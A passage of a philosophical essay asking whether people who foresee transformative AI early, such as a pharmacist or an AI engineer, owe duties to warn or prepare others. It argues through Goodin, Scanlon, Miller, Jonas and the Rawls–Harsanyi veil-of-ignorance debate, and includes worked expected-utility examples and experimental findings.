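Robert Goodin, another political philosopher, bases all special responsibilities on vulnerability. *The Vulnerability Principle* sets out his principle that people acquire a responsibility to protect others to the extent that those others are specially vulnerable or depend on their choices. He calls a special ability to help "the crucial factor in imposing the duty upon you in particular". *Special Vulnerability*, an essay that develops Goodin's idea, gives the example of an airline passenger who stops breathing. The duty to help falls more heavily on passengers who can perform resuscitation than on a philosopher who can't.

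The same essay contrasts a child floundering in a lake with another walking along the shore. Only the first is under threat, and nobody has a special responsibility to warn the second. This should trouble early foreseers, because most people who look at the public evidence see no threat, and the foreseer who thinks one is coming can't prove it. Goodin's principle also separates the pharmacist from the engineer, because people depend on the engineer for facts that nobody outside the company has, whereas they could read the pharmacist's evidence themselves.

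Miller's version assigns responsibility for putting things right according to each person's capacity to do so. He worries that "capacity" mixes effectiveness with the burden of helping, because the strongest swimmer may also be the most frightened. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019) replies that capacity should mean only ability and opportunity. On this view, a swimmer in work clothes has as strong an obligation to save a child as an equally good swimmer in a swimsuit, even though the rescue will ruin the clothes. Early foreseers often face this problem. The employee with the best evidence may have the most to lose, while an outsider who risks nothing may persuade nobody. It seems fairest for whoever would be most effective to speak and for other people to share the burden.

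Whichever version is right, foreseers owe this duty to anyone they could help, and it covers the pharmacist as well as the engineer. It supports warning others, and helping them prepare when that is easy. It gives less support to acting, because Singer excludes help that requires doing something wrong in itself, and trying to obstruct someone else's lawful project may be wrong in itself.

### Two ways of denying that knowledge creates a debt

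Many philosophers would accept all of this and still deny that the pharmacist has a special obligation in the strict sense. Like the woman at the bar, she would only be carrying out a duty that everyone has. By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's test, a reason is "agent-neutral" if anyone else in the same position to act would also have it. Suppose Mary would enjoy a good dinner and both Peter and Paul could buy her one. Her enjoyment gives each of them a reason to do so. If Peter is Mary's friend, he has a second reason, which Paul lacks however well placed he is. Physical nearness does not add a reason in the way friendship does, since someone miles away who can operate a rescue machine by pressing a button has the same duty to a drowning swimmer as a person on the bank.

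Knowledge looks like nearness on this test. Jeske observes that the two kinds of duty have the same form: if someone needs help and I can give it, I must, and if I have promised to do something, I must do it. The pharmacist's defenders might use this point to ask why promising is special when understanding is not. The most plausible answer is that a promise ties two particular people together, which understanding a graph does not do. The natural-duty view therefore seems right about the ability to help.

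A harsher critic would say that the pharmacist owes nothing. She did not build AI, fund it or promise anyone anything, and she read in her own time what anybody could have read. On the voluntarist view, which Goodin attributes to H. L. A. Hart, special duties can arise only from people's voluntary acts. Goodin rejects this view, and *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* agrees with him, on the ground that people have special responsibilities for animals, which cannot receive anyone's consent.

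The critic can find better support in contractualism. In one of Scanlon's cases, city officials have to move hazardous waste. They warn every household and put up barriers, but one resident climbs over out of curiosity and damages her lungs. Scanlon thinks she has no complaint, whether or not she made a considered choice, because the officials gave her a proper opportunity to avoid the harm. Similarly, someone who absent-mindedly fails to collect theatre tickets on time is responsible for missing the play. By late 2026 newspapers regularly report forecasts of transformative AI, so the public has arguably had a proper opportunity to avoid harm too.

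But the officials delivered leaflets, made announcements on radio and television, and posted warnings at every entrance, which is much more than publishing a report. Residents could also stay safe by staying indoors, but reading about a transformation of society isn't enough to avoid it. And a passer-by must wade into the pond to save the child even if he didn't push the child in. The critic is right that the pharmacist owes no compensation and wrongs nobody by keeping her ordinary life, but that doesn't show she may keep quiet when a conversation would help.

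### How much a duty to help can demand

Singer accepts that, as the world is, people ought to work full time to relieve great suffering, apart from the rest they need to stay effective. His stronger principle could be even more demanding for early foreseers, because they believe the stakes are enormous. Suppose a year of campaigning has one chance in a million of sparing all eight billion people a disaster. On average, that is like sparing 8,000 people, and hardly any sacrifice looks large by comparison. But nobody can measure a chance that small. One in a trillion would fit the evidence about as well, and the average would then be 0.008 of a person.

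Scanlon's theory avoids some of this, since contractualists compare individual people's complaints and don't add them together. If a remote chance of harm makes for a weak complaint, no single stranger has much of a complaint against the pharmacist for declining to campaign. But contractualism can be very demanding. Ashford has argued that the reasoning behind the Rescue Principle also supports a Stringent Principle, under which it would be wrong not to save someone even if doing so took most of one's income and much of one's spare time. Thomas Nagel suspects that, in the present state of the world, someone could reasonably reject any principle of aid. A principle that takes all of a person's time fails to respect her as someone with a life of her own, but a starving person can say that a principle that lets her starve also fails to respect her.

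Early foreseers have a further reason for a limit on the sacrifice that donors to famine relief lack. A moral principle has to apply to everyone in the same situation, including people who are convinced but mistaken. In the earlier example, 135 of the 195 convinced people were wrong. A rule that all of them must give up their careers would waste 135 careers to get 60 well-founded efforts, most of which would probably fail anyway. The people bound by that rule could reasonably reject it, but they could hardly reject a rule that required a few honest conversations. For someone with no other tie to AI, Scanlon's "slight or even moderate" sacrifice seems about right.

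### Helping to bring the danger about

The engineer has another tie to AI, because he helps to build it:

1. People who help to cause a harm that they could reasonably foresee owe more than others do towards preventing or repairing it.
2. People who build or fund AI help to cause whatever harm it does.
3. They can reasonably foresee some of that harm.
4. They therefore owe more than others do towards preventing or repairing it.

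*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) defends reasoning of this kind for people who develop civilian AI that armies and militias may use. It imagines a machine that kills a random person if you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If you know nothing about the machine, you are not responsible for the death, although your breathing caused it. But someone who throws a rock at a person's head can't escape responsibility by refusing to think about where it will land. The standard is what people could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they did. Developers can reduce their responsibility by taking precautions, such as having people with varied perspectives test what a system can do, or monitoring its use in conflicts.

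It is easier to foresee that an army will use a chatbot than how AI might transform society, so the third premise needs some care. The engineer can foresee a serious risk that his company's models will cause large-scale harm, but he can't be expected to know exactly how.

Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, considers whether people who emitted greenhouse gases before anyone could see the danger are responsible for the harm. He supposes that the risk of harmful warming became common knowledge around 1985. Earlier emitters deserve no blame, because they neither knew nor should have known, but people can be responsible for repairing harm without being to blame for it. If a factory's waste turns out years later to have damaged a river, the owner normally has to clean it up or pay compensation, even if nobody could have foreseen the damage. Miller allows for exceptions where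 the causal link is very indirect or where the work also brought large benefits to the wider community, and AI companies would probably claim both.

But Miller does not think early emitters were much like the factory, because their emissions did little damage by themselves and later generations could have cut back once they knew. He contrasts them with ten travellers who load their bags onto one camel. The early bags do no harm alone, but all ten travellers share responsibility when the camel collapses, because the collapse was predictable and the later travellers had to add their bags. Researchers who worked on neural networks in the 1980s resemble the early emitters. An engineer who expects every rival company to build on his results is closer to one of the travellers, although his rivals, unlike the later travellers, could stop. Foresight does not create the duty here, but an engineer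 who can predict what others will add to the load has less excuse for adding to it himself.

Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, doubts that contributing to a collective harm always creates special responsibilities to its victims. One difficulty is that small contributions are so common. The pharmacist may pay for a chatbot, and her pension fund probably owns shares in a chip maker. If any contribution were enough, most people in rich countries would have special responsibilities, so this ground needs a threshold that reflects how much difference a person makes.

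Some contributors may have to answer for outcomes even when they are not at fault. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who set an AI agent's rules are in this position, because having had an opportunity to take precautions before the agent acted is enough to make them answerable for what it does.

People who contribute to the technology owe their duty to those it endangers. This duty supports warning and preparing. It also gives them a stronger reason to act than merely being able to help does, at least when acting means changing their own work. An engineer who refuses to train a model imposes far less on strangers than someone who sabotages it.

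### Holding a role

Some people have a duty to watch for danger because it is part of their job:

1. People who take on a role take on the duties that come with it.
2. Some roles include looking out for certain dangers on other people's behalf.
3. Some early foreseers hold such a role, and the effects of AI are among the dangers it covers.
4. They therefore have a duty to look out for those effects and report what they find.

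Scientists are the obvious candidates for a role-based obligation, but some have argued that their role instead exempts them. The physicist Percy Bridgman held in 1947 that knowledge is so valuable that society should free scientists from worrying about its consequences. Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, accepts that a role can sometimes release people from ordinary duties. A defence lawyer, for example, need not report a client's past crimes. But lawyers can be exempt only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering crime, and nobody has the equivalent job in science. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, Hans Bethe calculated that the explosion could not set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, a risk that hardly anyone outside the project could have thought to check. Overseers who took over the job of considering such risks would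 have to follow every research decision and have the power to change it, which would leave scientists with almost no autonomy.

Douglas's argument weakens the case for treating role as a separate ground of obligation. In her view, everyone has a duty to think about consequences, and people keep that duty when they become scientists. Their role mainly affects how much foresight others can expect of them. Scientists discuss the implications of their work all the time, so it is fairly easy to establish what a particular researcher should have foreseen. For example, an engineer whose colleagues signed *Pacing the Frontier* can hardly claim that the danger never came up.

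*The Responsible Scientist*, by the philosopher John Forge, gives a more detailed account of what scientists owe. According to a review by Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir, Forge holds scientists responsible for outcomes they foresee and for some they were in a position to foresee. Michael Polanyi had argued that nobody can predict what research will find or how people will use it. Forge replies that scientists who apply for patents have to predict uses, though he concedes that when several lines of work converge, the result may surprise everyone. The reviewers object that Forge imagines scientists as isolated reasoners and neglects competition, institutional power and hidden information. Their objection is fair when applied to what an employee who sees only a small part of a project can foresee, but it doesn't excuse an employee who did foresee the outcome.

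Forge requires scientists not to cause harm, but only encourages them to prevent it. By that standard, a university researcher who sees what AI companies are doing would be encouraged, but not required, to warn people. Expectations have since risen. *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* (Douglas, 2021) reports that recent statements of scientists' responsibilities include benefiting humanity, and present social responsibility as coming with the freedom to do research.

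Roles outside science may matter as much. *Professional Responsibilities* sets out Goodin's view that professionals have duties because their clients are vulnerable to their choices. If he is right, a careers adviser or pension fund trustee can have a duty concerning AI without being involved in building it. An adviser who privately expects most paid translation to disappear, but still recommends a translation degree, lets down the student who asked. The adviser owes this duty to clients rather than to the world, and it supports warning and preparing within the limits of the job. It covers outsiders whose clients rely on their judgement about the future, but not a pharmacist whose customers rely on her judgement about medicines.

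### Foresight as a duty in itself

The philosopher Hans Jonas approached the matter from the other end. He asked what people with great technological power ought to know, and Jonas (1980), in *Technology and Responsibility*, offers an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. To act responsibly, people need knowledge on the same scale as the effects of their actions.
2. The effects of modern technology accumulate and keep changing the conditions in which people act.
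3. People who develop and use such technology therefore have a duty to find out where it leads.

In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas argues that all earlier ethics assumed that human action, and therefore responsibility, had a narrow range. He thinks that technology has widened that range, that knowledge has become "a prime duty" and that ignorance is no longer an excuse. He also admits that the knowledge can never really be adequate, because the ability to predict lags behind the ability to act. A duty that nobody can fully carry out is odd, so the sensible reading is that people must find out what they can and be careful about the rest. Jonas's rule for the rest, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, is never to gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole.

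Jonas's argument supports a duty to acquire foresight, which is different from a duty that comes from having it. Early foreseers have already acquired it. The argument supports a duty to warn only if people should seek foresight for the sake of those affected, so that keeping the results secret would defeat the purpose. That premise is plausible, but it relies on the duty to help or on the duties of contributors. The argument is most useful against powerful people who have not looked ahead, such as a chief executive or minister who has never asked where AI is going. It gives them reason to hold back until they know more, and they owe this restraint to humanity, including people not yet born.

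| Ground | Owed to | What it supports | Does it cover an outsider who read the evidence well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to help | Anyone the foreseer could help | Warning, and easy help with preparing | Yes |
| Contribution | People the technology endangers | Warning, preparing, and acting by changing one's own work | Only if the outsider helps to fund or build AI to a significant degree |
| Role | Clients or the public, depending on the job | Warning and preparing within the job | Only if others rely on the outsider's judgement about the future |
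| Technological power (Jonas) | Present and future people | Finding out, then restraint | Hardly, since the outsider's power is that of a voter and customer |

### If knowledge brings duties, ignorance pays

A duty that comes with knowledge gives people a reason not to know. In the earlier example, 19.5% of the thoughtful people who looked into the question became convinced. If conviction brings a duty that takes D hours of work, the expected price of looking is 0.195 × D hours. Suppose that some people would give nothing to know the answer, that others would give up to 100 hours, and that the rest are spread evenly between. Of every 1,000 people, those for whom knowing is worth the price will look, and the total work they do for others is:

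1,000 × (1 − 0.00195 × D) × 0.195 × D hours

A duty of 100 hours produces about 15,700 hours of work, and one of 250 hours produces about 25,000. But a duty of 400 hours produces only about 17,200, because so few people look, and above 513 hours nobody looks at all. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes people who would honour a duty once they had it but would rather not acquire it. It ignores those who would look and then pretend to be unconvinced. Early knowledge can also be profitable, which gives people a reason to look. Even so, the example shows how a more demanding duty can produce less help.

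This incentive problem does not prove that the duty is unreal. People can avoid the duties of parents by not having children, but parents still have those duties. The analogy is imperfect, because deciding not to look leaves any danger in place, while deciding not to have children leaves nobody in danger. Singer distinguishes between what we should require of others and what we ought to do ourselves. On that distinction, the incentive problem is a reason not to demand too much of foreseers in public, but it does not excuse the pharmacist, who has already looked.

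The usual reply to people who prefer not to know is that ignorance can itself be a fault. Douglas takes her definitions of recklessness and negligence from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A person who knowingly creates an unreasonable risk is reckless, and one who does so unknowingly, but through their own fault, is negligent. Feinberg counts wilful blindness as a form of negligence. A landowner who burns the brush off a dry field is negligent if he doesn't think about how to control the fire, and reckless if he sees the risk and goes ahead anyway. He is responsible in both cases when the fire spreads. An engineer who avoids reading safety reports gains little, because he is then negligent instead of reckless.

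The reply works well for the engineer because he is lighting a fire, but the pharmacist isn't. To blame her for not looking, we would need a duty to look for people who need help, and the pond case suggests that any such duty is limited. Someone who never takes the path past the pond has done nothing wrong, but a walker who hears a splash and a shout and then puts on headphones has, because he had a sign that something was wrong and an easy way to check.

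As of late 2026, almost everyone who follows the news has heard a warning about AI. If hearing one created a duty to inquire, the duty would bind nearly everyone, so it would not be special. It would also have to be light, because AI is only one of many things people are warned about. A citizen who spent 40 hours checking each of fifty alarming predictions, about threats such as pandemics, wars and solar storms, would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Most people can reasonably spend an hour or two on the question of AI and leave the rest to others.

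The duty to look harder is still special, and it falls on people who build AI, control it or advise others about the future. It is less clear whether the few people who look have a further duty because the public relies on them. Imagine a village below a dam, where only one house has a view of the wall. If the family in that house has agreed to keep watch at the villagers' request, it has a role and must keep watching even when this is inconvenient. A family that merely happens to live there has the natural duty to shout when it sees a crack. Most early foreseers are like the second family, since nobody appointed them. Organisations such as METR, which publish their findings for others to rely on, are closer to the first.

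## Testing the obligation behind a veil of ignorance

If one family in a village below a dam can see the wall, the other villagers would like that family to shout whenever it sees a crack. The family may be less keen, especially after a false alarm or two. Each side judges the duty from its own position. One way around this is to ask what rule they would all choose before they knew who would live where.

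The philosopher John Rawls calls this restriction on people's knowledge the veil of ignorance in *A Theory of Justice* (1999). In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi points out that he used the idea first and argues that Rawls drew the wrong conclusion from it. Their disagreement matters to early foreseers because a duty to warn can pass one version of the test and fail the other.

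### Two versions of the veil

Rawls imagines people who have to agree on the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it. They don't know their class, wealth, talents, generation or goals in life, or even whether they tend towards optimism or pessimism. They know general facts, such as the laws of economics and psychology. Because nobody knows what would benefit them in particular, nobody can bargain for special treatment, and an argument that convinces one person will convince them all.

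These people also have no evidence about how likely they are to end up rich or poor. Rawls thinks they would therefore refuse to gamble on probabilities and would choose the set of principles whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. Once equal liberties and fair opportunities are in place, this rule leads to what he calls the difference principle, under which inequalities are acceptable only if they improve the prospects of the worst-off group.

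Harsanyi has people behind the veil assume that they are equally likely to be anyone. In a society of n people, the chance of being any particular person is then 1/n. They choose the arrangement with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much people value what happens to them. If u₁ is the first person's utility, u₂ the second's and so on, the expected utility is:

(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

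The right-hand side is the average, so a self-interested person who might be anyone will prefer the society in which people are best off on average.

Harsanyi thinks that a person who lived by maximin would soon end up in a mental institution. Suppose you live in New York and can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires you to fly out the next day. Because the plane might crash and kill you, maximin requires you to take the dull job, however safe the flight. Rawls agrees that maximin is usually a bad guide. He recommends it only where the probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, where people care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and where the alternatives include outcomes they could hardly accept. He thinks the choice of a society's basic principles meets these conditions, partly because people have to be able to justify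 it to their descendants.

Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using probabilities. When you choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, you reveal which result you think is at least as likely as the other. By the same reasoning, people who always plan for the worst outcome are acting as if it were nearly certain. This is a good point about consistency, but someone who has to estimate a probability may still be right not to risk other people's lives on that estimate.

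### The duty of mutual aid

Rawls uses the veil to choose duties for individuals as well as principles for institutions. He reserves the word "obligation" for requirements that people take on voluntarily, such as by making a promise or accepting an office. Natural duties apply without any such act, and *Natural duties* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015) lists among them mutual aid, Rawls's name for the duty to help someone in need. The test is whether people would have agreed to this duty without knowing if they would be the pharmacist or her sister.

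Rawls gives two reasons why people behind the veil would agree to a duty of mutual aid. A person in need usually gains far more than the helper loses, so everyone can expect to benefit over time unless they are much more likely to have to give help than to need it. The duty also lets people trust that others would help them, which is valuable even if they never need help. Rawls gives this second reason more weight.

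Early foreseers easily meet the condition about chances. If one person in a hundred foresees a danger, someone behind the veil is ninety-nine times as likely to need a warning as to have to give one. The argument from confidence is less clear-cut. People might feel safer if they knew that anyone who saw a catastrophe coming would tell them. But if everyone who was convinced of a danger had to give a warning, there would be many warnings, most of them false, and people might trust them less.

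Rawls's comparison of gains and losses is also harder to apply to warnings about AI. He has in mind one person helping another who badly needs it, whereas someone who warns the public about AI may lose a career to give thousands of strangers a small benefit each. Rawls releases people from mutual aid when helping would mean a considerable loss to them, so he would probably consider this kind of warning admirable but not required. Harsanyi also limits the duty, because most people would rather live under a fairly relaxed moral code than one that demands constant sacrifice, and he counts this preference as part of their utility. A very demanding duty can therefore lower average utility even if it produces useful warnings.

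### Is early foresight like a talent?

Rawls also holds that nobody deserves their natural talents or the social position they were born into. In his view, people may profit from such advantages only on terms that also benefit those who lack them. He describes the distribution of talents as "in some respects a common asset". If early foresight is a similar advantage, foreseers may have an obligation to use it partly for the benefit of the rest of society.

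Luck plays a large part in who foresees transformative AI. It helps to have studied mathematics, to have friends in San Francisco and to have free evenings for reading about computing trends. Foreseers might answer that they made an effort to learn that other people didn't make. Rawls would say that the willingness to make an effort also depends largely on a fortunate upbringing, a claim many people find hard to accept. But some cases don't depend on that claim. For example, an engineer who learned about an unreleased model because his desk was near the team that trained it can hardly say that he earned the information.

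But foresight is harder to verify than talent. A violinist can prove her talent by playing, but nobody can reliably tell someone with foresight from a confident person who is wrong until the predicted event happens or fails to happen. If society treats foresight as a common asset, it will often be sharing mistaken predictions. In addition, the difference principle applies to institutions such as taxes, schools and property law, so it has more to do with who should keep the profits of early knowledge than with what the pharmacist should tell her sister.

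Rawls remarks that less fortunate people do not generally gain from policies that reduce the talents of others, and this point carries over best. People behind the veil would want some of their number to look ahead, so they would avoid a duty so heavy that it discouraged curious people from looking. They would also notice that foresight is much easier to share than talent, since the pharmacist can explain most of what she knows in an afternoon, while the violinist can't give her ability to anyone else.

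### What people behind the veil must not know

Suppose the people behind the veil consider the rule "Anyone who foresees transformative AI must warn others". They would probably accept it, but nobody could follow it, because people who foresee transformative AI and people who only think they do feel equally sure. A usable rule has to bind everyone who believes they foresee it. The people choosing the rule must therefore not know whether they will become convinced or whether their conviction will be true.

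Rawls also requires principles to be general, which excludes proper names and descriptions rigged to pick out particular people. A duty that applied only to believers in transformative AI would come close to breaking this requirement. A general version would cover anyone convinced that a great upheaval is near. Since people behind the veil don't know which generation they belong to, they would have to accept that the rule also bound Henry Adams, who used coal figures in his forecast. Rawls also excludes principles that would defeat themselves if everybody acted on them, and a duty to broadcast every strong conviction might well defeat itself. The most promising rule would bind only people who have checked their prediction, and would require them to tell others how likely they think it is.

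The economics website Econlib (2014) published an objection to the whole method, doubting that what people would choose in ignorance of obvious facts is a plausible guide to what they should do. The foreseer sets aside what she knows only while choosing the rule and can use all her evidence when applying it, so the objection may be less damaging here than it seems.

Objecting that nobody ever agreed to anything behind a veil would not help the foreseer. Rawls imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the greatest average happiness, and that he would have accepted the risk of being a slave himself. The slaves might reply that no such choice ever took place. Rawls thinks this is the wrong reply, since the agreement was always hypothetical. In his view, they should show that people behind the veil would reject the slaveholder's principle. Similarly, a foreseer who dislikes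 the duty to warn has to show that people in general would refuse it.

The veil works less well between generations. Rawls's imagined people know they are all alive at the same time, so they could agree to save nothing for later generations. To prevent this, Rawls has to add the assumptions that they care about their descendants and want principles they would wish earlier generations to have followed. A duty to prepare for AI on behalf of people not yet born needs these assumptions, unlike a duty to warn one's neighbours.

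### A community of 1,000 people

Imagine a community of 1,000 people, 10 of whom become convinced that transformative AI is coming. Each of the ten loses 20 units of utility by warning the others, through lost time, reputation and perhaps friendships. If the ten are right, the other 990 each gain 1 unit because they can prepare. If the ten are wrong, the others each lose 0.1 units through worry and wasted effort. Let p be the probability that the ten are right, given that they are convinced.

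On Harsanyi's test, each person has 10 chances in 1,000 of being convinced and 990 of not being. A duty on all ten changes a person's expected utility by:

(10/1,000) × (−20) + (990/1,000) × [p × 1 − (1 − p) × 0.1] = 1.089p − 0.299

The result is positive if p is above about 27%. If one warning does as much good as ten, and only one person has to give it, the total cost falls from 200 units to 20:

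(1/1,000) × (−20) + (990/1,000) × [p × 1 − (1 − p) × 0.1] = 1.089p − 0.119

In that case, p only has to exceed about 11%. Even if warning were no burden, p would have to exceed about 9%, because false alarms do some harm.

The calculation gives each person an equal chance of being anyone, to reflect the idea that everyone's interests count equally. Those chances provide no evidence about whether AI is coming, so p has to come from elsewhere. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, a thoughtful person's conviction supported a probability of about 31%, enough to justify a duty on all ten to warn. When salaries and friendships also encouraged the belief, the probability fell to about 16%, which would justify requiring one warning but not ten. Even 31% is only slightly above the threshold for requiring all ten to warn. If each of the 1,000 people would give up 0.05 units to avoid living under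 any such duty, that threshold rises to about 32%.

The result depends more on what people know than on any of this. If they knew the ten were right, they would accept the duty, since it would raise average utility by 0.79 units. If they knew they would be among the 990, and cared only about themselves, they would want the duty whenever p was above about 9%, because somebody else would bear the burden. If they knew they would be among the ten, they would reject it at any probability.

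Rawls's concern for the worst off suggests judging a duty by how it affects the worst-off person, although he doesn't use maximin to settle individual duties. If everyone starts out equally well off, a person who has to warn ends up at −20, which is worse than anyone would be without the duty. The duty therefore fails this test for any value of p, even if only one person has to warn.

This result assumes that people who receive no warning miss only a small gain. Suppose instead that they each lose 100 units when transformative AI arrives, perhaps because they lose their livelihoods, and that a warning would prevent this loss. The worst-off people are at −100 without the duty and at −20 with it, so the duty passes the test based on the worst-off, however unlikely the danger is. It passes Harsanyi's test if p is above about 0.3%.

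Maximin compares how badly off people end up, not how much difference a rule makes to them, which can give strange results. If a warning saved each person only 1 of the 100 units, the duty would still pass, because the worst off would improve from −100 to −99. Or suppose the ten who must warn are translators near retirement, who will lose 100 units whatever they do, while everyone else can still change course. The duty would leave the translators at −120, so it would fail, although it would save each of the other 990 people 100 units.

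Other rules for choosing without probabilities are available. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four, including maximin and minimax regret, which comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Under minimax regret, people work out how much they might wish, after the event, that they had chosen differently, and they make the largest possible regret as small as they can. When a warning brings each person a gain of only 1 unit, a foreseer may regret the duty by 20 units, while nobody can regret its absence by more than 1, so the duty fails. The rules give different answers in the other cases:

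| What is at stake | Harsanyi's test: duty on all ten passes if p is above | Worst-off test | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning brings each person a gain of 1 | About 27% | Fails | Fails |
| A warning saves each person from a loss of 100 | About 0.3% | Passes | Passes |
| People will lose 100, and a warning saves them 1 of it | About 27% | Passes | Fails |
| The warners will lose 100 too, and can save only the others | About 0.3% | Fails | Passes |

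The worst-off test counts less against a duty to warn than its first result suggests. Rawls recommends maximin only where some outcomes are nearly unacceptable. If a warning would help others only slightly, and the warner would lose some time and a few friends, nobody faces such an outcome, so Rawls's conditions give no reason to use maximin. They fit much better when people who are not warned could lose everything, and then the duty passes the test unless the warners would be even worse off.

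Sharing the burden also helps. If the 990 compensate the ten in full, each of the 990 gives up about 0.2 units and the warners lose nothing. The 990 then expect a net gain whenever p is above about 27%, and no group expects to lose. A strict follower of maximin would still object that each of the 990 loses about 0.3 units if the alarm is false. In practice, a community could share the burden by paying someone to watch for dangers, as the villagers might pay the family with the view.

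All of this assumes that one person's units can be compared with another's, that everybody hears and believes the warning, and that the ten are either all right or all wrong. The size of the audience matters most. The pharmacist might lose 0.1 units by talking with her sister, and the sister might gain 10 if the forecast is right and lose 1 if it is wrong. A duty to have that conversation passes Harsanyi's test if p is above 10%. A duty to address the whole country, for someone who loses the same 20 units by doing so, could pass at nearly as low a probability, but only if people listen.

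### What people choose in experiments

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tested the veil on real people in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*. Participants considered a dilemma as if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be, then answered an ordinary version of it. In one case, a law could require a self-driving car to swerve, in which case the participant would have a 1 in 10 chance of dying, or to stay on course, which would make it 9 in 10. People who had done this exercise were more likely to favour the greater good when they later judged a policy for such cars. The same happened with a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a real choice between a more effective and a less effective charity.

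In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked 414 people in one study and 1,276 in another who should get scarce ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic. Older participants usually opposed giving priority to younger patients, but came to favour it when they had to choose without knowing whether they themselves were young or old. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to apply the veil to people who foresee transformative AI early, because they also have an interest in the answer. Some would like to avoid a demanding duty, and others may enjoy thinking they have an important one.

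These results do not show that people prefer Harsanyi's version to Rawls's. *Moral Decision Making* objects that participants in the 2019 experiments were told the exact odds and asked to answer from self-interest. They therefore faced a known risk, as in Harsanyi's version, whereas the people in Rawls's version don't know the odds. Maximin also gives little guidance about the car, because the worst outcome is that somebody dies, and that happens whichever law is in force.

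In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) designed a choice in which the two theories do conflict. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four with help from an AI assistant, and some positions in the group had many trees while others had few. Participants chose whether the assistant would help the worst-placed members or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the best-placed. Half chose before learning their own position, and half chose after.

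In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-placed were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, and in the next three they were between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. In the fifth, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no significant effect. They also gave participants a new position and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-placed would now gain by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30% of the others.

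The veil seems to have reminded participants to be fair more than it led them to insure themselves. In the first study, whether a person mentioned fairness in their reasons explained 51% of the variation in choices, while attitudes to risk explained only 6.5%. Risk attitudes should have explained much more if participants were mainly looking after themselves, as Rawls and Harsanyi both assume people behind the veil do. But the stakes in a tree-harvesting game with a maximum harvesting bonus of £1.50 are far lower than those of risking one's career, and no participant had to decide what a person with an uncertain forecast owes to others. Concern for the worst off would not settle that question by itself, because the worst-off person might be the one who has to warn.

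Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. By the same reasoning, the findings of Weidinger and colleagues would support giving priority to the worst off, which can require a different choice. If a judgement disappears once people stop knowing how it affects them, that is good evidence that self-interest was distorting it, but it doesn't show that the new judgement is true. Weidinger and colleagues accept that experiments can inform this debate but cannot settle it. The veil is even less useful for judging the forecast, because a person can think impartially about her duties and still be wrong about when AI will arrive.

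### Does AI put people behind a real veil?

*The Singularity Is a Veil of Ignorance*, an essay published in the newsletter Forward Pass in 2026, argues that AI is turning the thought experiment into something like a real situation. If you walk in a random direction, tomorrow's surroundings will probably look much like today's, but if you fly in a random direction, a better guess is the average of everywhere on Earth. Similarly, the essay argues, people who expect AI to change the world a great deal should expect their future lives to look less like their present ones and more like an average human life. For an American, this might mean an income of about $30,000 a year after tax or, with still more uncertainty, something closer to the world median of about $3,500.

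The essay concludes that people who can't predict their own place have a selfish reason to want a society in which a randomly chosen person does well. It appeals to Rawls, but a random draw from all of humanity is closer to Harsanyi's version, and it is open to Rawls's objection that nothing supports assuming an equal chance of being each person. Being unable to predict your income isn't evidence that you will get the average one. The answer also depends heavily on whether you average over Americans or everyone alive, since the American average is more than eight times the global one.

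One objection is that rich people may stay rich. Forward Pass grants that many of the future's well-off will come from today's well-off classes, but expects AI to change the value of wages, property and particular shares so much that many other people who are well-off today will lose their place. It mentions the fear among well-off people in Silicon Valley of falling into a "permanent underclass", and suggests that they might give up some power to protect themselves.

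The essay holds that people should act more as Rawls recommends in proportion to their uncertainty about where they will end up, but on a yes-or-no vote a good deal of uncertainty may change nothing. Suppose that a policy takes 10 units from everyone in the richest fifth and gives 30 to everyone in the poorest fifth. A person with an equal chance of landing anywhere expects to gain 4 units. A rich person who thinks she has a 70% chance of keeping her place and a 30% chance of a random one expects to lose 5.8 units, so she still has a strong self-interested reason to oppose the policy. Self-interest would lead her to support it only if her chance of keeping her place fell below about 29%.

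A rich person who fears the future can also respond in ways that help no one else, such as buying land or shares in chip makers. People behind Rawls's veil can't do this, because they don't know what they own. Real uncertainty may therefore make some people more generous and others more selfish.

Early foreseers present a further difficulty, because they can guess their future place better than most people can. An engineer at an AI company doesn't know how he will fare, but he may own shares in the company and has some idea of which skills will keep their value. Someone who expects no great change thinks she already knows her place, and plans on keeping her job. If people like these two negotiated rules for a world with transformative AI, he could favour terms that suited people like him, which Rawls designed the veil to prevent, and she might not notice.

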